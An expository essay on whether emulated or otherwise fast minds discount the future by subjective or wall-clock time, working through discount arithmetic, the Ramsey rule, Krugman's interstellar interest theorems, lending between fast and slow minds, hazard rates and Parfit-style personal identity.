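# Whether fast minds discount the future by subjective or wall-clock time, and whether that makes them impatient

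## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Discounting means giving a good less weight because it comes later. A person who takes 100 dollars today over 105 dollars next year is discounting, and so is a government that gives a dam's flood protection less weight because it will come generations from now. Economists usually measure discounting with a discount rate, the proportion of value that a good loses per unit of delay. Human brains all run at roughly the same speed, so a calendar year holds about the same amount of thinking and living for everyone, and nobody needs to specify which clock measures the delay.

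A mind on computer hardware could break that link, because electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons fire. The economist Robin Hanson writes about "ems", human minds emulated on a computer at a chosen speed. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he gave roughly 1,000 times human speed as his best estimate. Such a mind would live through about 83 years of its own time in one calendar month. If it discounts by its own time, next month matters to it about as little as the world 83 years from now matters to a human with the same discount rate. If it discounts by the calendar, it can think about a problem for decades of its own time and still regard the answer as arriving almost at once.

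### Two clocks and one rate

Wall-clock time is what ordinary clocks in the outside world measure. Older forum discussions call it "sidereal time", a term from astronomy. Subjective time is time measured by the mind's own processing or experience. The speed factor, k, is the amount of subjective time that passes per unit of wall-clock time, with a human at k = 1. A mind at k = 1,000 gets through a subjective year in a little under nine hours, and a mind at k = 1,000,000 in about half a minute.

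A discount function is the rule that gives the present worth of a future good for each possible delay. The usual one is exponential. A good that will be worth V when it arrives, t years from now, has a present worth of

V · exp(−ρt)

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the discount rate. Each further year takes off the same proportion of whatever value remains. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace this model to a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier economists had explained choices over time by a mixture of motives, among them the uncertainty of life, the wish to leave something to one's heirs and a weak imagination for future wants. Samuelson folded the whole mixture into the single rate. He called the assumption arbitrary himself, and economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and looked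 like compound interest. Nothing in the formula fixes the clock. It has a place for a delay, and in 1937 there was only one kind of delay to put there.

Suppose a mind discounts at 3% per subjective year, so ρ = 0.03, and lives through k subjective years per calendar year. If a good with undiscounted value V is t calendar years away, the mind waits kt subjective years for it and values it now at V · exp(−ρkt). An ordinary calendar discounter with a rate of kρ would assign the same value. So **a rate of ρ per subjective year is a rate of kρ per calendar year**, as long as k stays constant.

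At a 3% discount rate, value halves in about 23 subjective years (the natural logarithm of 2, 0.693, divided by 0.03). The calendar time this takes depends only on k.

| Speed factor k | Subjective time in one calendar month | Rate per calendar year | Value halves after | Present worth of a good one calendar month away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 44 minutes | 0.00003 | 23,000 years | over 99.999% |
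| 1 | 1 month | 0.03 | 23 years | 99.75% |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 30 | 8.4 days | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | 30,000 | 12 minutes | practically nothing |

A rate of 30 per year applies continuously to the value that remains, as in radioactive decay, so a good never loses more than all of its value. After a full calendar year at k = 1,000, the fraction left is exp(−30), or about one part in ten trillion.

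For a mind that discounts at 3% per calendar year, a good one month away keeps 99.75% of its value, whatever the mind's speed. In the mind's own time, the rate is 0.03 divided by k, or 0.003% per subjective year at k = 1,000. At that rate, a good loses half its value after a delay of 23,000 subjective years. With the same speed-up and the same 3%, a mind barely cares about next month if it discounts by subjective time, but is more patient than any human has ever been if it discounts by calendar time.

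### What a subjective year is a year of

The conversion rule assumes that a subjective year is a definite quantity, which is less certain than the arithmetic. The phrase can mean the number of processing steps, how long an experience feels, or the amount of inner change, such as new thoughts and memories. These mostly go together in an ordinary waking person, but they can differ. *Sentience and clock speed* gives the example of a stimulant drug, which causes racing thoughts that may make it seem that more time has passed, while the speed of the basic neural computations probably hardly changes. Conversely, a program that repeats one identical thought a million times would run a great many steps with almost no inner change.

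Counting processor cycles gives only a rough guide to how much thinking a machine does. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, estimates that the brain needs about 1,000 cycles of its basic neural frequency for one second of thought, and supposes that a more efficient machine might need only 100. Two machines with the same clock frequency could then differ tenfold in how much thinking they do per second, so k is best read as a measure of thinking done, with human thinking as the unit.

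Philosophers have debated felt duration mainly because of its bearing on welfare, and in particular on whether a pain that feels twice as long counts for twice as much. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and felt duration*, argues that nobody has an account of subjective duration on which it plausibly matters in this way. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends subjective time with thought experiments in which every function of a mind slows down or speeds up together. Neither is about discounting, but anyone who proposes a discount rate per subjective year also needs to say what a subjective year measures. If processing, feeling and inner change run at different rates, "3% per subjective year" gives three different discounts for a benefit next month.

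### Three kinds of impatience

People use "impatient" to mean several things, each of which might or might not be true of a faster mind. The sense closest to the arithmetic is steep discounting, which means giving up a lot of later value for a little sooner value. Whether speed makes a mind impatient in this sense depends on whether it discounts by subjective or wall-clock time.

Waiting can also be unpleasant in itself. N. W. Senior, a nineteenth-century economist whom Frederick and colleagues quote, counted holding back from an available enjoyment among "the most painful exertions of the human will". On Senior's view, people would naturally treat present and future alike, but they favour the present because self-denial hurts. Discounting shrinks the value of the reward, while the discomfort of waiting is subtracted from it, and the two lead to different choices. Suppose a mind does not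 discount at all but suffers one unit of discomfort per subjective year of waiting, and is offered a prize worth 50 units in one calendar month. At k = 1 it would suffer less than a tenth of a unit, so it accepts. At k = 1,000 it would suffer 83 units, so it refuses, but it would accept a prize of 500. A mind with the 3% subjective rate and no dislike of waiting would, at k = 1,000, value a prize a month away at 8% of its size, however large the prize. It would trade the 50 for anything above 4 now, and the 500 for anything above 41. The discomfort may also be easier to get rid of than discounting, since a mind that can slow or pause itself need not sit through the wait.

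Haste is different from impatience. A hasty mind acts while more thought or evidence would still be worth the delay. An impatient mind need not be hasty. One calendar day gives a mind at k = 1,000 about 2.7 subjective years to think, and if it discounts at 3% per subjective year, the delay reduces the value at stake by about 8%. If the extra thinking would improve the result by a tenth, even a mind that discounts this steeply does better to take the day. A mind that does not discount at all can still be hasty if it acts on the first plan it thinks of.

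### Where the question came from

*Age Induced Acceleration* (2015) finds only a few economists who accounted for how a person's sense of time changes over a lifetime, starting with Wolf in 1970 and including Samuelson in 1976. A year may feel shorter at seventy than at seven, but that change is small compared with a thousandfold speedup.

The version with fast minds came up on LessWrong in 2010, in an argument about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Commenters were comparing preserving one person, who might then live for billions of years, with using the same money to save people from measles. One suspected that a discount rate of 1% a year would favour the measles patients. Another asked, "By sidereal or subjective time?", and pointed out that faster hardware could avoid most of the loss from discounting if the rate applied to sidereal (wall-clock)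 time.

The value of a revival depends heavily on that reply. At a discount rate of 1% per subjective year, an endless life adds up to only 100 discounted years (1 divided by 0.01), while forty more years for a measles patient add up to about 33. Ignoring the time in the freezer, one revival is worth about three patients. If the 1% applies per calendar year instead, a revived person running at k = 1,000 fits a thousand subjective years into each calendar year. The total approaches 100,000 discounted years, making one revival worth about three thousand patients.

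The commenter who had proposed the 1% rate favoured subjective time, arguing that a thousand years in the freezer contain no experience and so should bring no discount. Someone else replied that people seem to discount by calendar time, which would explain why so few take an interest in their own revival. At 1% per calendar year, a thousand frozen years shrink the value of what follows by a factor of more than twenty thousand. Another objection was that part of any sensible discount reflects danger. The freezer may fail or civilisation may collapse, however fast the mind inside runs. Commenters also raised lending between slow and fast minds, and whether any discounting would remain after properly accounting for risk.

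*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* took up fast minds on a larger scale the following year. Its central case is a brain-like mind on electronic hardware at k = 1,000,000. To such a mind, five minutes would be a decade, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, and a message to a distant computer would take a subjective day or two. The post also argues that accelerated civilisations would turn inwards. It claims that an expedition to a nearby star already costs far more than its discounted returns could justify, because the same resources would do more good in better computers, and that each gain in speed raises this opportunity cost in proportion.

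Several readers took this as a claim about impatience. One agreed that thinking a million times faster would make anyone very impatient, but said that living a million times longer should make up for it. Another objected to an apparent hidden assumption that a mind which does a century's thinking in a day will care as little about tomorrow as humans care about the next century. This reader argued that the "natural" discount rate depends on how long the machine expects to last and on its planning horizon, the point beyond which its expectations about the world are no better than guesses. The post's author denied having meant to tie discounting to subjective time and tended to agree about lifetimes and horizons, but admitted that it was hard to show why the connection should always hold. Elsewhere in the thread, the author said that the case against starships rested on economics and did not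 really depend on speed.

The choice of clock would still make an enormous difference to the starships. If a voyage pays off after 100 calendar years, discounting at 3% per calendar year leaves about 5% of the payoff's value, which could make the voyage worthwhile if the prize is large enough. At 3% per subjective year and k = 1,000,000, the remaining fraction has about 1.3 million zeros after the decimal point, which is too small for any prize in the reachable universe to make up for.

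Hanson's blog post *Long Views Are Coming* is about the failure of present institutions to plan for the distant future. As one remedy in a world of ems, Hanson suggests putting slower ems in charge of long-term choices, "as they would naturally have longer term views". The post gives no argument for this remark. It follows if ems discount by subjective time, or if they dislike delays because waiting is tedious. If they discount by calendar time, a slow em is exactly as short-sighted as a fast one. Hanson also observes that even immortals can put the short run first, which casts some doubt on the idea that long life makes people patient.

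Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's reasoning about the slowest em that would make economic sense. Halving an em's speed halves its computing bill but leaves the cost of storing its memories unchanged, so slowing it further saves little once storage is the main expense. Using the prices of the time, Hanson estimated that this happens at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. At the middle figure, a discount rate of 3% per subjective year halves the present value of a reward for every 230 billion or so calendar years of delay, many times the present age of the universe.

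### The candidate answers

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a mind at k = 1,000 values a good one calendar month away at 8% of its full value if discounting follows the subjective clock. If discounting follows the wall clock, the好 good keeps 99.75% of its value, whatever the mind's speed.

A more complicated answer gives each cause of discounting its own clock. The chance that a war destroys the good might follow the calendar, while a bare preference for the near over the far might follow subjective time. The rates can be added once both are expressed per calendar year, so r per calendar year and ρ per subjective year give a total of r + kρ. Suppose the 3% consists of 2% for outside dangers and 1% for bare preference. The split makes no difference for a human, but at k = 1,000 the total is 0.02 + 10 per calendar year, and the good a month away keeps about 43% of its value. Nearly all of the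 loss comes from the 1% for bare preference. Any part of the rate that follows the subjective clock, however small, will outweigh the rest at a high enough speed, so on this answer it matters a great deal whether that part is small or exactly zero.

Or a fast mind might not discount at all. One commenter on the 2011 post argued roughly this about artificial minds, saying that what matters is whether an outcome raises utility in the long run, however long the wait feels to the mind. Such a mind would give the good its full value whether it came next month, next century or after a million subjective years. It could still have reason to prefer the good sooner, if waiting is a burden or if it could use the good in the meantime.

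## Interest, growth and risk: reasons to discount that come from the outside world

Some reasons for wanting a good sooner lie outside the mind that wants it. Money in hand can earn interest. People who expect to grow richer will have less need of an extra dollar later than they have now, and anyone may die before a distant good arrives. Economists connect these reasons in the Ramsey rule, an equation for the interest rate:

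r = ρ + σg

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, use the rule r = ρ + σg to work out how interest rates would change if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. Here r is the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Time discounting, ρ, covers both the preference for the present in itself and the chance of dying. The growth rate of consumption is g, and σ measures how much people care about keeping their consumption even over time. Someone who expects to be far richer next year, or to die before then, has little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract that person's money. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

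In a world of humans, every rate in the equation is per calendar year. For a faster mind, the terms come apart. A loan falls due on a date, and a debt grows no quicker because the debtor thinks quickly, so r follows the calendar. So does g, as long as growth depends mostly on things like building factories. The parameter σ has no clock, because it compares one percentage with another: how far the worth of an extra unit falls when consumption rises by 1%. That leaves ρ. If a mind discounts at ρ per subjective year, its Ramsey rule per calendar year is

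r = kρ + σg

Solving for g gives (r − kρ)/σ, the rate at which the mind wants its spending to grow when the market interest rate is r. If g is positive, the mind puts off spending and lends. If g is negative, it prefers to spend early and borrows if it can.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive the ordinary version of the rule from a thought experiment in which an agent gives up one unit of consumption now, invests it and consumes the proceeds later. On the best plan, no such shift in either direction leaves the agent better off, and that condition is the Ramsey rule. They also give a simpler rule for a single reward: the agent should wait while the reward's proportional growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and collect when the two are equal. If a reward builds up steadily, like water running into an empty tank, its proportional growth rate after τ years is 1/τ per year,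 so an agent who discounts at 3% a year should collect after 33 years. A mind at k = 1,000 with a rate of 3% per subjective year should collect after 12 days, or 33 subjective years, when the tank holds a thousandth as much. If it discounted only by calendar time, at 3% a year, it would wait 33 calendar years, or 33,000 subjective ones.

### Interest on a fast ship

The best argument that interest follows the calendar comes from a humorous paper by the economist Paul Krugman, *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, written in 1978 and published in 2010. Krugman asks how merchants should calculate interest on goods that travel close to the speed of light. He calls the subject silly but insists that the analysis makes sense. The question is difficult because clocks on a fast ship run slow compared with clocks on the planets. A voyage that lasts n years by the planets' clocks lasts n·√(1 − v²/c²)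 years on board, where v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light.

A merchant on the planet Trantor fits out a ship, loads it with local goods, exchanges them on Earth for Earth goods and sells those back home. The trip pays if the revenue at the end covers the outlay at the start plus interest. If each leg takes N years by the planets' clocks, a merchant who stays at home will demand that

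revenue ≥ outlay × (1 + r)^(2N)

A merchant who travels with the cargo ages less, and might propose a gentler test:

revenue ≥ outlay × (1 + r)^(2N·√(1 − v²/c²))

Suppose the ship travels at 0.8c and the round trip takes 20 years by the planets' clocks. The square root, √(1 − 0.8²), is 0.6, so 12 years pass on board. At 5% interest, the home test requires a return of 2.65 times the outlay (1.05 to the power of 20), while the ship test requires only 1.80 times (1.05 to the power of 12). A cargo that doubles the merchant's money therefore passes the ship test but fails the home test.

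Krugman decides between them by treating interest as an opportunity cost, since the merchant could have bought a bond on Trantor with the same money. When the ship returns, that bond has grown for 20 years and pays 2.65 times its price, however few years have passed for the crew. A merchant who doubled the money has done worse than one who bought the bond and made the same trip without cargo, so the home test is right. Krugman's First Fundamental Theorem of Interstellar Trade generalises the result by stating that, between planets that share a frame of reference, interest on goods in transit should be calculated using the planets' clocks, not the ship's.

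The traveller can still calculate in ship time, but has to convert the interest rate. A bond that grows 2.65-fold over 12 ship years pays about 8.5% per ship year. The 1.80 figure comes from applying the planets' rate to ship years.

Krugman argues that a merchant who settles on Earth, and so never returns to cash the bond, can sell it on arrival to someone about to travel the other way. The buyer will pay a price based on what the bond will be worth at the end of that journey. As long as there is traffic in both directions, competition between shippers makes the cargo and the bond equally profitable. By the Second Fundamental Theorem, interest rates on the two planets will also be equal. A Trantorian can ship goods to Earth, invest the proceeds there for some years and ship Earth goods home, and competition keeps the return from doing this equal to the return on a bond at home.

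Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the consequences of ever faster computing, applies both theorems to computer systems whose parts are out of sync. The bond argument is even simpler for a single fast mind than for a ship. A bond that pays 5% a year pays 5% whether its owner experiences one subjective year in that time or a thousand. At k = 1,000, the owner earns about 0.005% per subjective year.

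The physics of time dilation does not carry over to fast minds. Motion slows everything on the ship together, including the crew's ageing, engine wear and food spoilage. A faster processor doesn't change the mind's surroundings, so its hardware still wears out at the ordinary rate and the yearly risk of fire in its building stays the same. Motion can also only reduce the traveller's time. A crew at 0.8c has, in effect, a k of 0.6, and no ship can push k above 1. Finally, a fast mind can trade throughout the wait, whereas a ship between stars is cut off from the market.

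The theorem also does not determine when the merchant should spend the money, which matters for impatient minds. Suppose interest is 5% a year, and a project costs 100 now and pays 110 in one calendar year. To a mind at k = 1,000 that discounts at 3% per subjective year, the 110 is worth almost nothing now. But it can borrow 104.76 against the 110, pay the 100 and spend the other 4.76 at once, so it should take the project, as a patient mind should. As long as a mind can borrow and lend freely at the market rate, its impatience affects when it spends but not which projects it takes. If it could not borrow, the same mind would turn this project down.

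### An economy that doubles every month

On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that an em economy would double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years or so at present. A monthly doubling is a continuous growth rate of 8.3 per calendar year (12 times 0.693). For an em at k = 1,000, that is one doubling in 83 subjective years, or about 0.8% per subjective year. The present economy grows at 4.6% a year by the same measure. So although the em economy would grow much faster than ours by the calendar, the typical em would experience slower growth than we do. Hanson also expects an em's mind to become too fragile to compete after about a subjective century, so a typical em would see its economy double about once in its working life.

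This depends on growth not speeding up in proportion to thought. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls it a myth that faster minds greatly speed up growth. He argues that the em economy grows fast mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as machines. He estimates its doubling time partly from how long today's factories would need to produce their own mass, which depends more on metal and heat than on thinking.

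The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), disputes the number, saying that political, technological and social bottlenecks will keep the world economy from ever doubling even in a year. Commenters replied that an em needs little beyond hardware, electricity and a connected site, all of which factories might multiply quickly. Slower growth would widen the gap between the doubling time in calendar years and in subjective years. If the economy kept doubling every 15 calendar years, an em at k = 1,000 would wait 15,000 subjective years for each doubling.

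Suppose loans pay interest at the growth rate of Hanson's economy, and every mind discounts at 3% per subjective year. Dividing the interest rate by k gives a loan's return per subjective year for the lender.

| Speed factor k | Interest per subjective year | Compared with a 3% discount rate | What the mind does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 832% | far above | lends |
| 100 | 8.3% | above | lends |
| 277 | 3% | equal | neither |
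| 1,000 | 0.83% | below | borrows |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | far below | borrows |

A human-speed saver lends 100 for a month in return for 200, a promise the saver values today at 199.50. The em at k = 1,000 borrows the 100 and owes 200 in a month, which it values today at only about 16. Both think they have an excellent bargain. If the loan compounded at that rate for a calendar year, the saver's 100 would double twelve times and reach about 410,000.

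### Who ends up in debt to whom

In the 2010 LessWrong discussion of cryonics, one commenter concluded that fast minds would end up in debt to slow ones, because with interest rates set in calendar time, slow minds would be more willing to lend and fast minds more willing to borrow. The commenter saw no harm in this, since fast minds would earn more and could afford the payments, and expected biological humans, unable to compete intellectually, to live off the interest.

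Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about humans without assuming that ems are impatient. In *The Age of Em*, humans can no longer earn wages, but those who own any capital at the start become rich because the economy grows so fast. Humans' total wealth rises quickly even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

Whether fast minds could carry large debts is less clear. Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that faster ems would tend to be richer, since they have some choice in how to use their time and their time is worth more. But up to perhaps a million times human speed, thinking twice as fast also costs about twice as much in hardware, energy and cooling, and he expects competition to push nearly all em wages close to those costs. An em with nothing left over has little to offer a lender and cannot save much. Tannira and Bettencourt show that an agent close to subsistence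 looks extremely impatient in standard measurements even if its underlying time preference is ordinary, because it cannot afford to give anything up. An outsider who saw that fast ems never save could therefore not tell whether they discount by subjective time or are simply poor.

Another commenter in the 2010 thread doubted that minds of very different speeds would lend to each other directly. A slow lender could not keep track of which fast borrowers deserved credit, and a fast borrower would not wait for the lender to decide. At k = 1,000, a bank that takes a week to approve a loan keeps the applicant waiting for 19 subjective years. The commenter imagined chains of intermediaries, each dealing with neighbours somewhat faster and slower than itself, and each intermediary would presumably take a cut.

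Fast minds might also default on their loans. Hanson compares humans in an em world to retirees today, whom workers hardly ever rob although they easily could. Sceptics answer that retirees need institutions to last a few decades, while a human who lends to ems at k = 1,000 for one calendar year needs the borrowers to keep a promise for a thousand years of their own time. Few human institutions have honoured a debt for that long. This risk would raise the interest that lenders demand, and might end such lending.

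Even if borrowers in a fast economy repay their loans, lenders might earn little, because interest on safe loans need not keep up with growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return on shares over safe loans rises from 6% to more than 20%. In such an economy, a slow saver would have to own risky shares to get rich.

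Bond markets also give reason not to infer expected growth directly from interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI. If investors had simply expected faster growth for everyone, yields should have risen under the Ramsey rule. In a simple model with σ = 2, the average fall corresponds to a drop of either 0.049 percentage points in expected growth or 0.098 percentage points in the annual risk of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Other explanations are that the gains go to wealthy households that save most of their income, or that AI makes government debt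 safer.

The most basic objection concerns the 3%. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Rogers calculates that evolution should produce an interest rate of ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year. That rate is tied to the length of a generation rather than to subjective or wall-clock time. One source of evolved impatience is that a child carries only half of each parent's genes, but an em that copies itself passes on everything. Hanson (1997), in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Evolved Preferences*, therefore expected a future of very patient minds that reproduce without sex. With interest at 0.83% per subjective year, an em at k = 1,000 has to discount at less than that to become a lender. If selection favours ems that save, it could push their discount rates below 0.83% fairly soon in calendar time, and much of the lending between minds of different speeds would stop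 or reverse.

### Dangers per day and dangers per thought

In the Ramsey rule, ρ includes the chance of dying, but that chance need not follow the same clock as the pure preference for the present. The risk from power cuts, wars between human states, floods in the data centre and the owner's planned shutdown depends on wall-clock time. Other risks depend on how much thinking the mind does. Each step of reasoning may introduce an error, and each new experience may shift a mind's values a little, until the mind that receives a reward no longer wants what its earlier self was saving for.

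Let h be the hazard per calendar year from events outside, and q the hazard per subjective year from the mind's own activity. If both are constant, they add up:

hazard per calendar year = h + kq

hazard per subjective year = h/k + q

The probability that nothing has gone wrong after t calendar years is exp(−(h + kq)t). The values h = 5% and q = 0.1% serve only to illustrate the pattern.

| Speed factor k | Hazard per calendar year | Expected time to failure, calendar | Expected time to failure, subjective |
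|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.050 | 20 years | 1 week |
| 1 | 0.051 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 11 months | 950 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9 hours | 1,000 years |

A fast mind lives most of its life before anything in the outside world is likely to harm it. Speed doesn't protect it from its own errors, which with these figures limit its expected subjective lifespan to 1,000 years (1 divided by 0.001) however fast it runs. Its expected lifespan in calendar time shrinks as it runs faster, unless q is exactly zero. A mind at k = 1,000,000 therefore has good reason to discount next week steeply even if it has no preference for the present, since by then it will probably have drifted or gone wrong.

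Hanson's ems face both sorts of danger. Their minds grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries, and this would happen even if the outside world stood still. Retired ems can run very slowly at little cost, but instability in em civilisation then limits how long they can expect to last. Grace observes that even if the em economy somehow lasted a thousand years, the slowest ems would in effect jump straight into whatever came next. At one ten-billionth of human speed, those thousand years take about three subjective seconds.

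Some outside dangers are easier to protect against than others. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate the risk m that an individual dies from the risk M that humanity dies out. A purely selfish person discounts by roughly m + M. A family that cares about its descendants and replaces each death with a birth discounts only by M, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. Backups could play the same role as births for a mind on a computer. Hanson thinks that ems could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 seconds of wall-clock time at k = 1,000. An em that regards the restored copy as itself would then lose very little if its processor burnt out. It would still die in a war that destroyed every data centre, so the risk of such a war remains part of h.

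The risk of war per calendar year, however, can rise when minds run faster. Caplan points out that if ems live through years in a day, a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation becomes a very high risk in each human generation. With a risk of 0.1% per em generation and k = 1,000, the chance of at least one conflict within a human generation is 63%. The hazard per calendar year depends on how fast the process that produces the danger runs, so a faster em society gives human bystanders more reason to discount, even though their own minds haven't changed. More generally, Growiec and Prettner note that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction.

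Speed can also shorten exposure to danger. Sandberg uses a distinction between state risks, which last as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition, and transition risks, which come from the step that ends it. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk, and a radical disarmament deal might carry a transition risk. Suppose that ending the dangerous condition takes 100 subjective years of research, and that the chance of an outside disaster is 1% per calendar year. At human speed, the probability of disaster before the work is done is 63%. At k = 1,000, the work takes about five weeks and the probability is 0.1%. Speed does not reduce the risk from the researchers' own errors, which at q = 0.1% per subjective year is nearly 10% over the whole project, and a faster schedule gives the rest of the world less time to notice those errors.

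Sandberg's account of identity helps explain why drift belongs with the dangers per thought. A person or an organisation can absorb only so much change before it loses what made it worth preserving, and the amount of change matters more than the time it takes. Faster processing uses up this "change budget" in less calendar time. Sandberg adds that an identity can survive gradual change even when the same change made at once would destroy it, so the hazard may depend on the pace of change as well as the total. If so, kq understates the hazard for very fast minds.

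### Fast change and slow projects

According to Sandberg, fast change usually brings more uncertainty and faster discounting. With faster discounting, the benefits of long projects, such as infrastructure or settlements on other planets, come too late to count for much. These projects are also less likely to be finished, because funding, technology and specifications change rapidly.

Tannira and Bettencourt give a formula for the effect of uncertainty. A cautious investor should subtract a penalty from an unpredictable investment's average growth rate, equal to half the investor's risk aversion times the variance of the growth. With a risk aversion of 2 and yearly swings of about 20%, the variance is 0.04 and the penalty is 4 percentage points a year. If faster minds packed ten years of such ups and downs into one, the variance per calendar year would rise tenfold and the penalty would reach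 40 points. An investment once worth holding for decades would no longer be worth holding for a year, unless its average growth had risen as well. The penalty applies to risky projects, whereas uncertainty makes safe assets more attractive. This is one reason uncertainty can lower the interest rate on safe loans while making people give up on long ventures.

Space travel is the slow project that writers on fast minds discuss most. Comparing a starship with Krugman's bond shows that its opportunity cost doesn't depend on how fast the investor thinks. If a starship takes 100 calendar years to pay off and the economy doubles every 15, the same money invested at home grows about a hundredfold in the meantime, so the voyage has to return about a hundred times its cost. That figure is the same for investors at k = 1 and at k = 1,000,000. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* claims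 instead that the opportunity cost of starships rises in proportion to speed. Its author conceded the point in the comments, agreeing that for a very fast thinker, the payoff from better computers slows by the same factor as the payoff from starships.

Speed can still make a voyage less worthwhile in two ways. First, if it makes the home economy grow faster, money kept at home earns more. With a doubling every month, that money would multiply over a century by a number with 362 digits, and no voyage could match that. By Hanson's account, however, most of that growth does not come from speed. Second, as Sandberg notes, the faster travellers can work, the more they lose by wasting an hour. A pilot at k = 1,000 who sits out a century-long voyage at full speed forgoes 100,000 subjective years of other work, while an investor who launches an unmanned probe can keep working and forgoes only the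 money. One reader of *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* replied that pilots could slow themselves down for the trip.

A civilisation may also delay a launch for reasons that involve no discounting. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) examines the case in which ships keep getting faster, so that a later ship may overtake an earlier one. Suppose the journey takes 100 years with today's ships and attainable speeds double every 15 years. A crew that leaves now arrives in 100 years, while one that waits 33 years needs only about 22 for the trip and arrives after 55. Once the journey takes less than about 22 years, further waiting adds more time than it saves. A civilisation that puts off its launch for a generation may therefore be choosing the earliest arrival, even though an outsider might call it short-sighted.

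Competition, by contrast, is a reason to set out early. A reader of the 2011 post argued that at a million times human speed, improvements in computing would soon run into physical limits in calendar time. Growth at home would then slow, and whoever had already claimed the resources of other stars would have a permanent lead. The author answered that growth might never stop. If it does stop, g falls towards zero, and neither growth nor the hope of a better ship gives a reason to stay at home. A fast civilisation's only remaining reasons to stay would be the risk of the voyage and whatever preference its members still have for the present.

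## Personal identity and pure time preference

A mind has a pure time preference if it cares less about something only because it comes later, apart from any effects of risk, growth or interest. Many philosophers think minds should instead be temporally neutral, counting a year of happiness the same in 2030 as in 2130. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who denied that coming earlier or later is a "reasonable ground" for caring more about one experience than another. John Rawls, who rejected Sidgwick's utilitarianism, agreed on this point. Derek Parfit imagined someone who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and called such patterns irrational because they draw an arbitrary line between otherwise similar pains. Defenders of temporal neutrality consider a preference for this month over next month just as arbitrary.

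If they are right, the pure rate of time preference is zero, and speed alone makes no one impatient because it at most multiplies that rate by k.

Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, reports that in a dispute over climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus set the pure rate of time preference at 1.5% a year, while Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference and kept 0.1% only for the yearly risk of human extinction. For a human, a benefit a century away keeps 22% of its value at Nordhaus's rate and 90% at Stern's. If a mind that lives 1,000 subjective years per calendar year (k = 1,000) applied the 1.5% to each subjective year, a benefit one calendar year away would keep about three ten-millionths of its value. Stern's 0.1% reflects an external risk, so it applies per calendar year however fast the mind runs, and the same benefit keeps 99.9% of its value.

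Neutrality is a disputable claim about how minds ought to value things. Podgorski points out that discounting can be faulted as arbitrary only if preferences need reasons, and David Hume thought they do not. On Hume's view, an emulation of someone who discounts would make no mistake by continuing to discount, so it still matters which clock its preference follows.

### What fades during the wait

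The best argument for the subjective clock also comes from Parfit. On this account, a person's self-interested concern for a later self rests on psychological connections between the two, such as memories, shared beliefs, and intentions that the later self carries out. Most people have many such connections with their self next week and fewer with their self in forty years. If concern may weaken as connections fade, discounting is not arbitrary, because the near and distant selves differ in a way that matters. These connections seem to fade through living, learning and forgetting, however many hours pass on the clock.

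Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, compares being frozen for one day with being frozen for a hundred years. Each freeze seems to take no time and is followed by ten hours of excruciating pain. Karhu predicts that almost everyone would be indifferent between the two, as far as the pain itself goes. But if the longer freeze lasted 1,000 years, someone who discounted at a pure rate of 1% per calendar year should prefer 24 years of continuous agony after it to ten hours of agony tomorrow. Connectedness gives no reason to discount the later pain, because the person who wakes up has the same memories, plans and character as the person who was frozen.

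Indifference between the freezes is evidence against discounting by calendar time, but a neutralist would be indifferent too. A case that distinguishes neutrality from subjective discounting has to keep the calendar delay fixed and vary how much life the person experiences during it. Suppose the ten hours of pain are one calendar month away, and the person can spend that month at human speed or at k = 1,000. If the person discounts by subjective time, the pain matters less when the month is fast. Many people might choose the fast month, but they might do so to gain 83 more years of life, which is a reason a neutralist can share.

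The table gives the weight of a pain at the end of each wait. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 1% of a mind's remaining connections fade each year of ordinary living, and that concern falls in proportion.

| Wait | 1% per calendar year | 1% per subjective year | By connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of ordinary human life | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 years in the freezer | 0.005% | 100% | 100% |
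| One month at k = 1,000, living and learning | 99.9% | 43% | 43% |
| One month at k = 1,000, repeating one thought | 99.9% | 43% | 100% |

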